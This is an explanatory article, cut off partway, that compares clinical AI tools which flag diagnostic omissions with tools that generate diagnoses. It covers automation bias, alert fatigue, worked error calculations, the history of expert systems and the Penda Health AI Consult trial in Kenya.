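# AI that flags possible diagnostic omissions and AI that generates diagnoses: how clinicians use each

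## What is the difference between flagging an omission and generating a diagnosis?

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps clinicians work out what is wrong with a patient. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. Early ones compared a patient's findings with hand-written profiles of diseases. Some current programs analyze medical images. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read clinical notes and write advice.

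A flagging tool reviews the clinician's work or the patient's data and warns that the clinician may have missed a finding, test or diagnosis. A generating tool produces a single diagnosis or a ranked differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the patient's signs and symptoms.

Both designs are meant to reduce diagnostic error. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system on the reduction of diagnostic errors* (Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues, 2006) ranks such error as the second leading cause of malpractice suits against hospitals. Few studies have compared the designs directly, and most trials tested models older than those now in use, so claims about which design works better usually rest on indirect comparison.

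### One patient under both designs

A hypothetical 61-year-old woman with diabetes comes to a clinic with nausea and upper abdominal pain. Her symptoms fit both gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, and a heart attack, which sometimes causes little or no chest pain in people with diabetes.

Under the flagging design, the clinician takes the patient's history, examines her, types "gastritis" into the record and prescribes an antacid. Software running in the background checks that entry against her age, her diabetes and her symptoms, and finds no electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick tracing of the heart's electrical activity. It displays the notice "possible cardiac cause, no ECG on file", which doesn't give a diagnosis. The clinician can order the test or close the notice, perhaps because a nurse has already done the ECG on a machine that isn't connected to the record.

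With software that generates diagnoses, the clinician enters the same history and symptoms before writing down any diagnosis. The software returns a list with heart attack at the top, followed by gastritis, gallstones and pancreatitis. The clinician decides which of these to test for and orders an ECG to check for a heart attack.

The patient gets an ECG either way, but the clinician's independent work differs. With flagging, the clinician reaches a diagnosis before the software checks it for omissions, whereas with generation the clinician judges candidates that the software supplies. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes AI as moving clinicians from decision-maker to reviewer, and it includes both flags and generated diagnoses in what they review. That is fair, since somebody has to accept or reject a flag too. But a flag about a missing ECG gives the clinician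 one claim to check, alongside reasoning the clinician has already written down.

### Where real tools differ

Few products match either half of that example exactly. They differ on at least four features, and the same product can resemble a flagging tool on one feature and a generating tool on another.

The software's output ranges from flagging something for a second look to giving a complete answer. In medical imaging, computer-aided detection (CADe) marks suspicious spots, while computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) classifies the lesion. Outside imaging, the narrowest output is a notice about a missing test, and the broadest is a single named disease with a treatment plan.

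Timing is the second feature. In a first-opinion workflow, the clinician sees the AI's answer before committing to one, and in a second-opinion workflow, the clinician sees it afterwards. The order matters because the first answer a clinician considers influences their later judgements, an effect called anchoring. A clinician who has already written "gastritis" is anchored to that diagnosis, while one who opens the software's list first is anchored to its top entry.

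Tools also differ in what triggers them. Some run only when a clinician asks, so the clinician has to suspect a problem before the tool can help. Ramnarayan and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians often underestimate their need for diagnostic help, and that how hard a case feels to them does not correspond to how well they handle it. The doctor treating the woman for gastritis feels no doubt, so he or she would never ask. Software that runs on every patient avoids this problem, but it also comments on the many patients whose doctors were right.

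That downside depends on the fourth feature, which is whether the output interrupts the clinician. A box that blocks the screen until the clinician responds will get attention, at least at first. An icon in the margin is less disruptive but easy to miss.

Because these features vary independently, the same list of diagnoses can serve as an answer or as a reminder. The clearest example is Isabel, a web-based program whose 2006 version served children's doctors. Ramnarayan and colleagues contrast it with older "expert systems", which doctors consulted when they were stuck. Those systems often took more than 15 minutes of data entry and returned 20 to 30 possibilities with detailed explanations. Isabel accepted a short description in ordinary language and returned ten diagnoses, unranked by probability. Its developers intended the list to remind doctors of diagnoses they might have forgotten.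 In their experiment, doctors and students recorded their own decisions on written patient cases (vignettes) before seeing the list.

If Isabel showed those ten diagnoses at the start of the visit, it would be a generating tool, with no change to its code. Even when used as a reminder, it is not a flagging tool in the strict sense, because it built its list from the clinical features alone and ignored what the doctor had already written down. The doctor still had to compare the two to find anything missing. A strict flagging tool makes that comparison itself and displays only the diagnoses the doctor has not written down.

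A flag can also suggest diagnoses. A notice that reads "no ECG on file; consider heart attack or pulmonary embolism" flags a missing test and offers a short differential diagnosis. *Clinical Decision Support*, a chapter from the US National Library of Medicine, describes similar software for ordering tests and drugs, which flags a bad choice and suggests good ones at the same time. So whether a tool counts as flagging or generating depends on how a particular clinic uses it, not on the product's label.

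### Errors, omissions and false alarms

In 2015 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine defined diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. If the first clinic sends the woman home with an antacid and another hospital finds her heart attack two days later, the clinic has still made a diagnostic error.

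A diagnostic omission is a finding, test or diagnosis that the clinician should have considered and did not. To count omissions, Ramnarayan and colleagues had two experienced pediatricians list, for each vignette, the diagnoses that a doctor had to consider for the child's care to be safe. A doctor who left any out had committed an error of omission. In one vignette, the list contained a common cold and meningitis or encephalitis, which are infections of the brain's lining or the brain itself. A doctor who wrote only "cold" had made an omission, regardless of the child's final diagnosis.

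Omissions and errors therefore overlap, but either can occur without the other. If the woman does have gastritis but the clinician never considered her heart, the diagnosis is right despite the omission. If the clinician instead suspects a heart attack, orders the ECG and misreads it, nothing has been omitted, so a tool that only checks for missing tests would not flag the error.

Three measures describe how accurate a warning is. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1,000 patients like this woman visit a group of clinics, 20 of them are having a heart attack, and a tool sorts them as follows.

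| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No warning | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool gives a warning, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it gives no warning, here 882 of 980, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct, here 18 of 116, or about 16%. A clinician who responds to every warning will find about five false alarms for each heart attack.

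The positive predictive value is low because heart attacks are rare in this group. In a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 such patients are having one, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would raise 180 correct warnings and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 69%. Clinicians can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figures about how a tool will feel to work with in their own clinic. A tool with good accuracy figures can still cause alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many unhelpful ones.

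These measures suit flags better than generated lists. Researchers usually judge a list by whether the correct diagnosis came first or whether it appeared anywhere. A longer list passes the second test more easily, but each added entry gives the clinician another possibility to rule out, much as a false alarm does.

The remaining terms concern the person reading the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. AHRQ adds that time pressure and heavy workload make it worse, which is unfortunate, because those are the conditions that lead clinics to buy the software. The tendency does no visible harm while the tool is right. Over-reliance is following a tool when it is wrong, and it can happen in two ways:

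- In an automation commission error, the clinician acts on wrong advice. The generating tool puts gallstones first for our patient, and the clinician sends her for an ultrasound of the gallbladder while her heart goes unexamined.
- In an automation omission error, the tool gives no warning and the clinician takes its silence as reassurance. Two of the 20 heart attacks in the table drew no warning, and a clinician who has come to depend on the notices might send both patients home.

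An automation omission error, which is a mistake in how a clinician relies on the tool, can easily cause a diagnostic omission, which is a gap in the workup.

Under-reliance is ignoring a tool when it is right. It happens even with good software and attentive users. Ramnarayan and colleagues reproduce the screens of one participant who left meningitis out of his workup, received a list from Isabel that included it, and changed nothing.

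### From the oracle to the critic

The choice between the two designs is older than most of the software that now uses either one. A group at the University of Pittsburgh developed INTERNIST-1 in the 1970s to generate diagnoses across all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, a physician famous for his diagnostic skill, supplied the medical knowledge, Harry Pople supplied the computer science, and Randolph Miller joined as a medical student.

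*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 possible findings. Each finding in a profile had an "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, for how strongly it should make a doctor think of the disease, and a "frequency", from 1 to 5, for how often patients with the disease have it. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects* (Randolph Miller, 2010) likens evoking strength to positive predictive value and frequency to sensitivity. For example, fever has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis because most patients with the disease have it, but an evoking strength of 0 because so many other illnesses cause it. Each finding also had an "import", from 1 to 5, for how badly it needed an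 explanation in any patient, regardless of the disease.

For every disease that could account for at least one of the patient's findings, the program kept four lists:

- findings the patient had and the disease explained;
- findings the disease should cause but the patient lacked;
- findings the patient had and the disease left unexplained;
- findings in the disease profile about which nobody had yet entered anything.

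The program used the first three lists to score each disease. An explained finding added between 1 and 80 points, depending on its evoking strength. An expected but absent finding subtracted between 1 and 30, depending on its frequency, and an unexplained one subtracted between 2 and 40, depending on its import. Diseases linked to a diagnosis the program had already reached earned a bonus. The program then identified the leading disease's rivals. It treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. If they explained more together, the patient might have both.

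If the leading diagnosis had no competitors, or led the nearest by at least 90 points, the program selected it. The designers set this margin just above the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. If the lead was smaller, the program displayed more questions for the user from the fourth list. After selecting a diagnosis, which it could not later retract, the program set aside the findings that diagnosis explained and started again on the rest.

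Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The program missed 18 of the 43 major diagnoses, while the hospital's own clinicians had missed 15 and the journal's invited expert discussants had missed 8. The program named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, and each group of doctors named 13. The case selection favored the program, because the team had reviewed 42 cases and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in its knowledge base. Its most common fault was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one patient, it treated low blood potassium as a result of a brain disturbance from liver failure, when low potassium can contribute to that disturbance, so it did not search for another cause of the low potassium. The team judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

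Still, INTERNIST-1 performed respectably on very hard cases, and accuracy was only part of the problem. Miller recalls that a single case took 60 to 90 minutes of the clinician's time, much of it spent describing the patient in the program's vocabulary. The program also took over the whole diagnosis, but the team came to see that clinicians needed help with only part of it, because few lose all their diagnostic ability on difficult cases.

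Miller and Masarie (1990) gave this way of working its lasting name in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. In the Greek Oracle model, the doctor gives the system the facts, waits, and receives a diagnosis. Miller and Masarie argued that the model's ambition had contributed to doctors' lack of interest in diagnostic expert systems. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because they were describing their own project.

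INTERNIST-1's successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the knowledge base but dropped the lengthy consultation. Doctors could ask it small questions and get answers within seconds or a few minutes. It still generated diagnoses. Given a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, it returned 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. But a doctor could also enter their own diagnosis for QMR to critique. The program then listed which findings the diagnosis explained, which expected findings were absent, and which unrecorded findings would be worth checking next. These lists correspond closely to ones that INTERNIST-1 had kept internally to calculate its scores, so the same kind of information could be used both to generate a diagnosis and to review a doctor's.

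Researchers outside the Pittsburgh group had already built programs around such reviews. In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), Perry Miller presented ATTENDING, a program that took an anesthetist's plan for a patient and discussed its risks and the trade-offs against other approaches. He argued that programs that simulate a doctor's decisions end up telling doctors how to practice medicine, and that critiquing the doctor's plan instead had social and medicolegal advantages. A companion paper, *ATTENDING*, suggested that doctors might find this approach more acceptable, but this was an expectation, since the program's users at the time were trainees in an experimental teaching setting.

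In *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* (1983), Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe describe how their group at Stanford adapted ONCOCIN, a program that recommended treatment for cancer patients, to critique doctors' plans instead. Doctors had found it annoying to override the program's recommendations. In the new version, the doctor entered a plan first, and the program commented on important differences between that plan and its own. The program still had to generate a plan for comparison. Many flagging tools today also generate an answer internally, but their designers have chosen not to lead with it.

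*Medical Critiquing Systems*, a later overview, describes the aim of such systems as checking human reasoning rather than replacing it. Today's diagnostic flags take their form from ATTENDING and ONCOCIN, but those systems checked treatment plans, so they provide no evidence that critiquing software catches missed diagnoses.

Like the oracle, critiquing systems also required someone to type everything in. A doctor confident enough to have a plan has little reason to spend time entering it into a second computer for critique. Electronic medical records could remove this step because they already hold the doctor's entries. Ramnarayan and colleagues considered working from these records ideal in 2006, but built Isabel as a standalone system because too few clinics had records that captured enough of the patient's story in words. Electronic records have since spread and LLMs can read free text,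 making possible tools such as AI Consult, an LLM that checks clinicians' entries in the background during visits at a group of Kenyan clinics.

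## Which errors can each design prevent, and which can it cause?

Software that checks every visit in the background, as AI Consult does, can catch only the errors that show up in the record. For the woman with upper abdominal pain, it can flag a missing ECG but not a misread one. A generating tool can prevent a wider range of errors because it supplies a whole answer. It can help a clinician who never thought of a heart attack or who ranked it below gastritis.

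Both designs can also cause errors that the clinician would not have made alone. The theory of these errors comes largely from aviation, where psychologists studied what pilots do when an automated aid fails.

### Why people check less when a machine is checking

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka tested whether such failures come from the machine or from ordinary inattention. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges and map were always right.

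The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions even though the correct reading was on the screen. Overall, the aid still prevented more errors than it caused. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84.

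The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt more strongly that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. So when someone reports low trust in an aid on a questionnaire, that is weak evidence that they are still checking.

Skitka tested possible remedies with another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing on the screen prompts them to look when the aid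 misses an event.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained such results through attention. They found that complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, apply this account to clinicians, who shift attention away from work that the software seems to handle and so become less aware of what is happening with the patient. They describe the habit as partly "learned carelessness". The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues argue that experts are no better protected than amateurs, but *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a trade-press article from PSQH, reports that people rely on technology less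 as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions. It also reports that familiarity with a tool can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts.

This kind of complacency is a sensible use of a busy clinician's time rather than laziness. Spending less time on what the software usually gets right causes problems only when the software fails.

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 papers from several fields to bring this research together for clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians. They noted that most studies found better overall performance with such software, but that people often failed to recognize the new errors it could introduce. They concluded that the effect appears "fairly robust and generic", as quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a legal article on automated decisions in government.

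### The error each design mainly invites

A flagging tool displays nothing for most patients, so its main risk is automation omission errors, in which clinicians miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. A generating tool nearly always displays an answer, and accepting it takes less work than constructing another, so its main risk is automation commission errors, in which clinicians follow incorrect advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make the same distinction in their experiments in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking missing advice to complacency and incorrect advice to automation bias.

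Each design can also cause the error associated with the other. Skitka's aid was largely a monitoring device, and it led to both kinds of error. This result weakens the apparent case for flags in a proposal that Janhonen and colleagues mention. The proposal, at least 25 years old, is to use automation only for monitoring wherever it should not replace human effort.

The same was true of the alerts that Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested on 120 senior medical students in Australia in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated system, and each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe. The system gave no alerts for three patients and correctly flagged the unsafe medicine for another three. For the last three, it missed the unsafe medicine and warned about a safe one instead. The students knew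 that the alerts were occasionally wrong and could open a drug reference at any point.

| Alerts | Missed the unsafe medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors, but students made more errors with wrong alerts than with no alerts. The 78% probably overstates the effect of a missing alert on its own, because the same patients also triggered a false alert, and a student who had just dealt with that alert may have felt that the problem was solved. The alerts also failed for half of the patients who had them, which few clinics would tolerate, and the task was prescribing rather than diagnosis.

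Interrupting the students, or giving them longer and more complicated cases, did not make them rely more on the alerts, which doesn't fit the attention theory well. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complicated cases weren't much harder than the simple ones, and that half-finished orders on the screen helped students resume after interruptions. They also cite studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, so a lack of attention to the right part of the screen cannot be the whole explanation.

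A flag that appears before a doctor has formed a diagnosis can also influence the doctor as a generated diagnosis would. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a hospital doctor named Patel describes opening a chart and seeing a banner warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before reading the history or examining the patient. Patel began to ask why the alert had fired instead of what might be wrong, and has seen doctors start antibiotics because of an alert when the patient's condition did not clearly point to infection. A colleague, Brodkin, replies that doctors without alerts also settle on a diagnosis too early, and that an alert may make them reconsider. Both argue from experience, without data. But an alert can make doctors reconsider only if they already have a diagnosis in mind, and Patel saw the banner before forming one.

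A generated list can cause an omission error when the true disease is not on it. If the woman's list contains only gastritis, gallstones and pancreatitis, nothing on the screen reminds the clinician to consider a heart problem. Janhonen and colleagues describe a study of ECG reading whose investigators recommended showing several possible diagnoses instead of one, partly to limit complacency.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, expects these models to lead clinicians into automation bias too. In one of its examples, a clinician starts antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal infection, which would be a commission error. LLMs might make the problem worse because their fluency makes weak answers sound certain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study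 that tested it directly.

### Counting errors with flags

A flagging tool removes some errors and adds others. A short formula keeps track of both:

errors left = e(1 − s·a) + (1 − e)·f·h

- e is the share of patients for whom the clinician makes an error before any flag appears.
- s is the share of those errors that the tool flags.
- a is the share of these correct flags that lead the clinician to fix the error.
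- f is the share of the clinician's correct decisions that the tool flags anyway.
- h is the share of these false flags that turn a right decision into a wrong one.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, with invented values of e = 0.20, s = 0.6, a = 0.5, f = 0.1 and h = 0.05. The clinicians make 200 errors. The tool flags 120 of them and the clinicians fix 60, which leaves 140. The tool also flags 80 of the 800 correct decisions, and the clinicians change 4 of those for the worse. The total falls from 200 errors to 144.

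This assumes that clinicians are as careful with the tool as they were without it. If complacency raises e to 0.24, they make 240 errors and fix 72 of them. With about 4 more from false flags, 172 errors remain. The tool still helps, but the four-point rise in e halves its benefit. With the other inputs unchanged, the clinic would be worse off than with no tool only if e rose above about 0.28.

Better software may not solve this. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier research in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias, so an upgrade that raises s might also raise e. A vendor can measure s and f by running the software on old records, but not e, a or h, which depend on clinicians using it.

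The formula also shows why a tool's detection rate alone is a poor measure of its benefit. If a tool flags 90% of errors and clinicians act on 20% of those flags, it removes 18% of errors. A tool that flags 40% of errors removes 32% if clinicians act on 80% of its flags.

### Counting errors when the answer comes first

When clinicians see a generated diagnosis before forming their own, the total depends on how often they adopt it:

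errors = w[q + (1 − q)·r] + (1 − w)(1 − p)·u

- w is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong.
- p is the share of right answers that clinicians adopt.
- q is the share of wrong answers that clinicians adopt.
- r is the error rate of clinicians who do not adopt the answer when the AI is wrong.
- u is their error rate when the AI is right.

In another invented example of 1,000 patients, the AI is wrong in 15% of cases, and clinicians adopt 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. When they do not adopt its answer, they err in 30% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 18.2% of those where it is right. The first rate is higher because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too.

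The AI is wrong for 150 patients. Clinicians adopt its answer for 75 of them, causing 75 errors. They reject it for the other 75 but still get 30% of those wrong, adding 22.5 errors. The AI is right for 850 patients, and clinicians adopt its answer for 680. They rely on their own judgement for the remaining 170 and get about 31 wrong, bringing the total to about 129 errors.

At the same error rates, clinicians working without the AI would have made about 200 errors. The AI's correct answers prevented about 124 of these, and its wrong answers caused about 53 new ones.

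If clinicians adopt 90% of wrong answers instead of 50%, the total rises to about 171 errors, which is still below 200 but more than the 150 the AI would have made alone. Their review makes the result worse here because they reject a fifth of the AI's right answers and only a tenth of its wrong ones. Clinicians improve on the AI's accuracy only if they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which means keeping p high and q low.

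In the calculation, clinicians are equally likely to adopt the AI's answer whether or not they would have been right alone. Real clinicians may hold on to a diagnosis more firmly when it is correct, in which case the AI's wrong answers would do less damage.

These totals do not rank the two designs. Modest changes to the invented inputs could put either one ahead.

A study of flags has to measure the clinicians' error rate with the tool on and off, and what they do after true and false flags. A study of generated answers has to measure how often the AI is wrong on the clinic's own patients, and report p and q separately. A single accuracy figure hides q because the AI is right most of the time. High values of q are plausible, since *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions cut very experienced mammogram readers' accuracy from 82% to 46%.

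### Rare conditions and alert fatigue

In the flag example, 120 of the 200 flags (60%) were correct. That percentage depends heavily on how often clinicians err. If they err on 2% of patients instead of 20%, the same software flags 12 real errors and 98 correct decisions, so only 11% of its flags are correct. Clinicians fix 6 errors, but the false flags cause about 5 new ones, for a net reduction of about one error.

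The same thing happens when a tool looks for a rare disease, as the earlier table of heart attacks showed. The odds that an alert is true equal the odds that the patient has the condition, multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). When sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, as in that table, the multiplier is 9. For a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, the odds go from 1:999 to 1:111, so fewer than 1% of alerts are true.

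For half of those alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.9%. Designers can raise specificity by requiring stronger evidence before an alert appears, but this usually lowers sensitivity. The tool then gives no alert for more of the patients who need one, and automation omission errors are more likely in those cases.

Checking for many conditions at once produces more false alerts. Suppose a tool screens each visit for 20 rare diseases, with a specificity of 95% for each. If the false alerts occur independently, about 64% of patients who have none of the diseases will trigger at least one.

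A clinician who has closed a hundred false alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Low base rates feed alert fatigue in this way, and a falls because clinicians stop reading alerts closely enough to notice the true ones. The harm from false flags also falls, since clinicians ignore those too. If fatigue halves both a and h in the example with a 2% error rate, clinicians fix 3 errors and make between 2 and 3 new ones, so the tool has little effect in either direction. Only trials in working clinics can measure how far a falls there.

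Liability gives developers some reason to keep adding alerts anyway. Janhonen and colleagues warn that developers who worry mainly about liability can make alert fatigue worse, and they note that clinicians may experience constant verification as pointless rubber-stamping. Alert fatigue and complacency can also occur together. A clinician can dismiss most alerts unread and still feel reassured when none appears, which lowers *a* and raises *e*.

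## Do background alerts reduce diagnostic errors in working clinics?

The fullest evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Doctors who read Penda's patient notes found fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had background alerts. A later randomized trial did not show that patients did any better with the alerts, and clinicians in the trial often failed to act fully on good ones.

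Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised year and who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor present. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders for some common conditions to its electronic record. Within a year, its clinicians followed national guidelines more than 90% of the time, against a national baseline of 40%, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. But the reminders covered few of the problems patients bring to a clinic, and gaps remained in history-taking and diagnosis. Penda then built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, to cover the rest.

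### Version 1: clinicians had to ask

In the first version, launched in February 2024, a clinician clicked a button in the patient's record and chose a type of feedback. The longest option returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, missing tests, gaps in the history, and treatment. This version was therefore closer to a tool that generates diagnoses for a second opinion than to one that flags omissions.

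Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used version 1 in about 60% of visits, which left about 40% unchecked. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found lower use in system logs from version 1's first eight months. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits and averaged 21.7% across 258,106 visits. The 60% figure may come from a later month, since Penda kept version 1 until January 2025.

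Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed staff about when they used the tool. Some clinicians consulted it for many kinds of tasks, but others used it only for cases that seemed complex or ambiguous. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that clinicians' overconfidence will limit the benefit of any tool that runs only on request, as Ramnarayan and colleagues had warned in 2006.

Many clinicians who asked for feedback then left their notes unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, all from visits where the clinician had requested the longest form of feedback. The reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the clinicians' original notes (37%), and 230 of those notes left out a critical possible diagnosis.

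The model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of records, and only 3.4% of its responses contained invented or inaccurate information. Some of these mistakes were trivial, such as expanding "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". Yet in 917 records (62%), clinicians made no changes in response to the advice. In 362 records, they continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

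The reviewers also found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of them (58%). By comparison, clinicians removed or reduced an existing risk in 118 records, which Agweyu and colleagues put at 22% of the cases where the model gave beneficial advice. They concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on good advice.

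The two percentages probably don't measure the same thing, which makes the gap between them less alarming. The team audited the harmful responses it had classed as major and found that most involved omissions, such as when the model endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "adopts" that kind of advice by keeping the existing plan, whereas following good advice usually means changing it. At least part of the gap may therefore reflect reluctance to change plans rather than a preference for bad advice. The study had no comparison group, and follow-up reviews found no patient whom the harmful advice had injured.

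### Version 2: alerts in the background

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with software that checks every visit. The check starts when a clinician fills in the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves to another field.

Suppose the clinician treating the woman with upper abdominal pain types "gastritis" in the diagnosis field and moves on to the prescription. The software sends GPT-4o everything in the record so far, without her name or other identifiers. It adds a summary of the relevant guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and examples of problems that deserve each level of alert. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action:

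- Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged. If the clinician edits the record, the software checks it again.

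Much of the work went into deciding when to run the check. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and were uncomfortable retracting them. Running the check as clinicians left each field solved that problem but caused a loop in testing, which engineers had to fix. Acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, so it triggered a new check of the unfinished notes, which produced another red alert.

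Penda set the alert thresholds mainly by rewriting the instructions and examples it gave the model. It had the model issue a red alert when vital signs such as temperature and heart rate were missing, because a clinician can't choose tests sensibly without them. Early versions also issued red alerts for missing details in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but resolving them all would have required clinicians to document far more than they normally did, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also stopped the software from requesting tests its clinics didn't offer. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the software had also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

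Penda also added the green check mark later, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Delays became a bigger problem once many clinicians were using the software at the same time, because responses arrived too late to be useful. Penda rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. It also chose GPT-4o for speed, over slower models that reason at length before answering.

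### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without displaying them. The first month was an induction period, and the main study period began on March 1.

The study covered 106 clinicians and reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. The difference looks like a pair of swapped digits, since the paper gives 20,589 visits with AI Consult and OpenAI's page gives 20,859. This doesn't affect the main result, which comes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

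A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from those visits. They did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made:

- 32% fewer errors in history-taking;
- 10% fewer in choosing tests;
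- 16% fewer in diagnosis (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%);
- 13% fewer in treatment (7% to 18%).

Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented a diagnostic error in one of every 18 visits. Combined with the 16% relative reduction, this implies that the share of visits with a diagnostic error, as judged by a physician who read the notes, fell from about 35% without the alerts to about 29% with them.

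Two physicians independently scored 1,387 of the visits, and they often disagreed about whether a diagnostic error had occurred. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At error rates like these, if one physician found an error, a second would have agreed only about half the time. This makes the absolute error rates hard to trust. It doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because random disagreement among physicians who don't know which group they are rating is more likely to make a real difference look smaller than to create a false one.

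The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the notes, and the models' ratings generally showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes for one language model to check, and another language model might rate the same features highly.

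OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten others worked for Penda, which had built the tool. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have influenced the result, but an independent test was still necessary.

Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. The difference was largest in visits that triggered many checks. All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said the tool improved their care, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial, but 21 of the 57 clinicians with access did not respond.

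### Coaching made the alerts work

The alerts had little effect at first. During the induction month, diagnostic errors were 6% lower with AI Consult and treatment errors were 4% lower, but both differences could easily have been due to chance.

Penda noticed the problem through its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. A high rate could mean that clinicians weren't seeing the alerts, weren't reading them or were choosing to disregard them. At the start of the study, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the red alerts were leaving problems in the record nearly as often as clinicians who couldn't.

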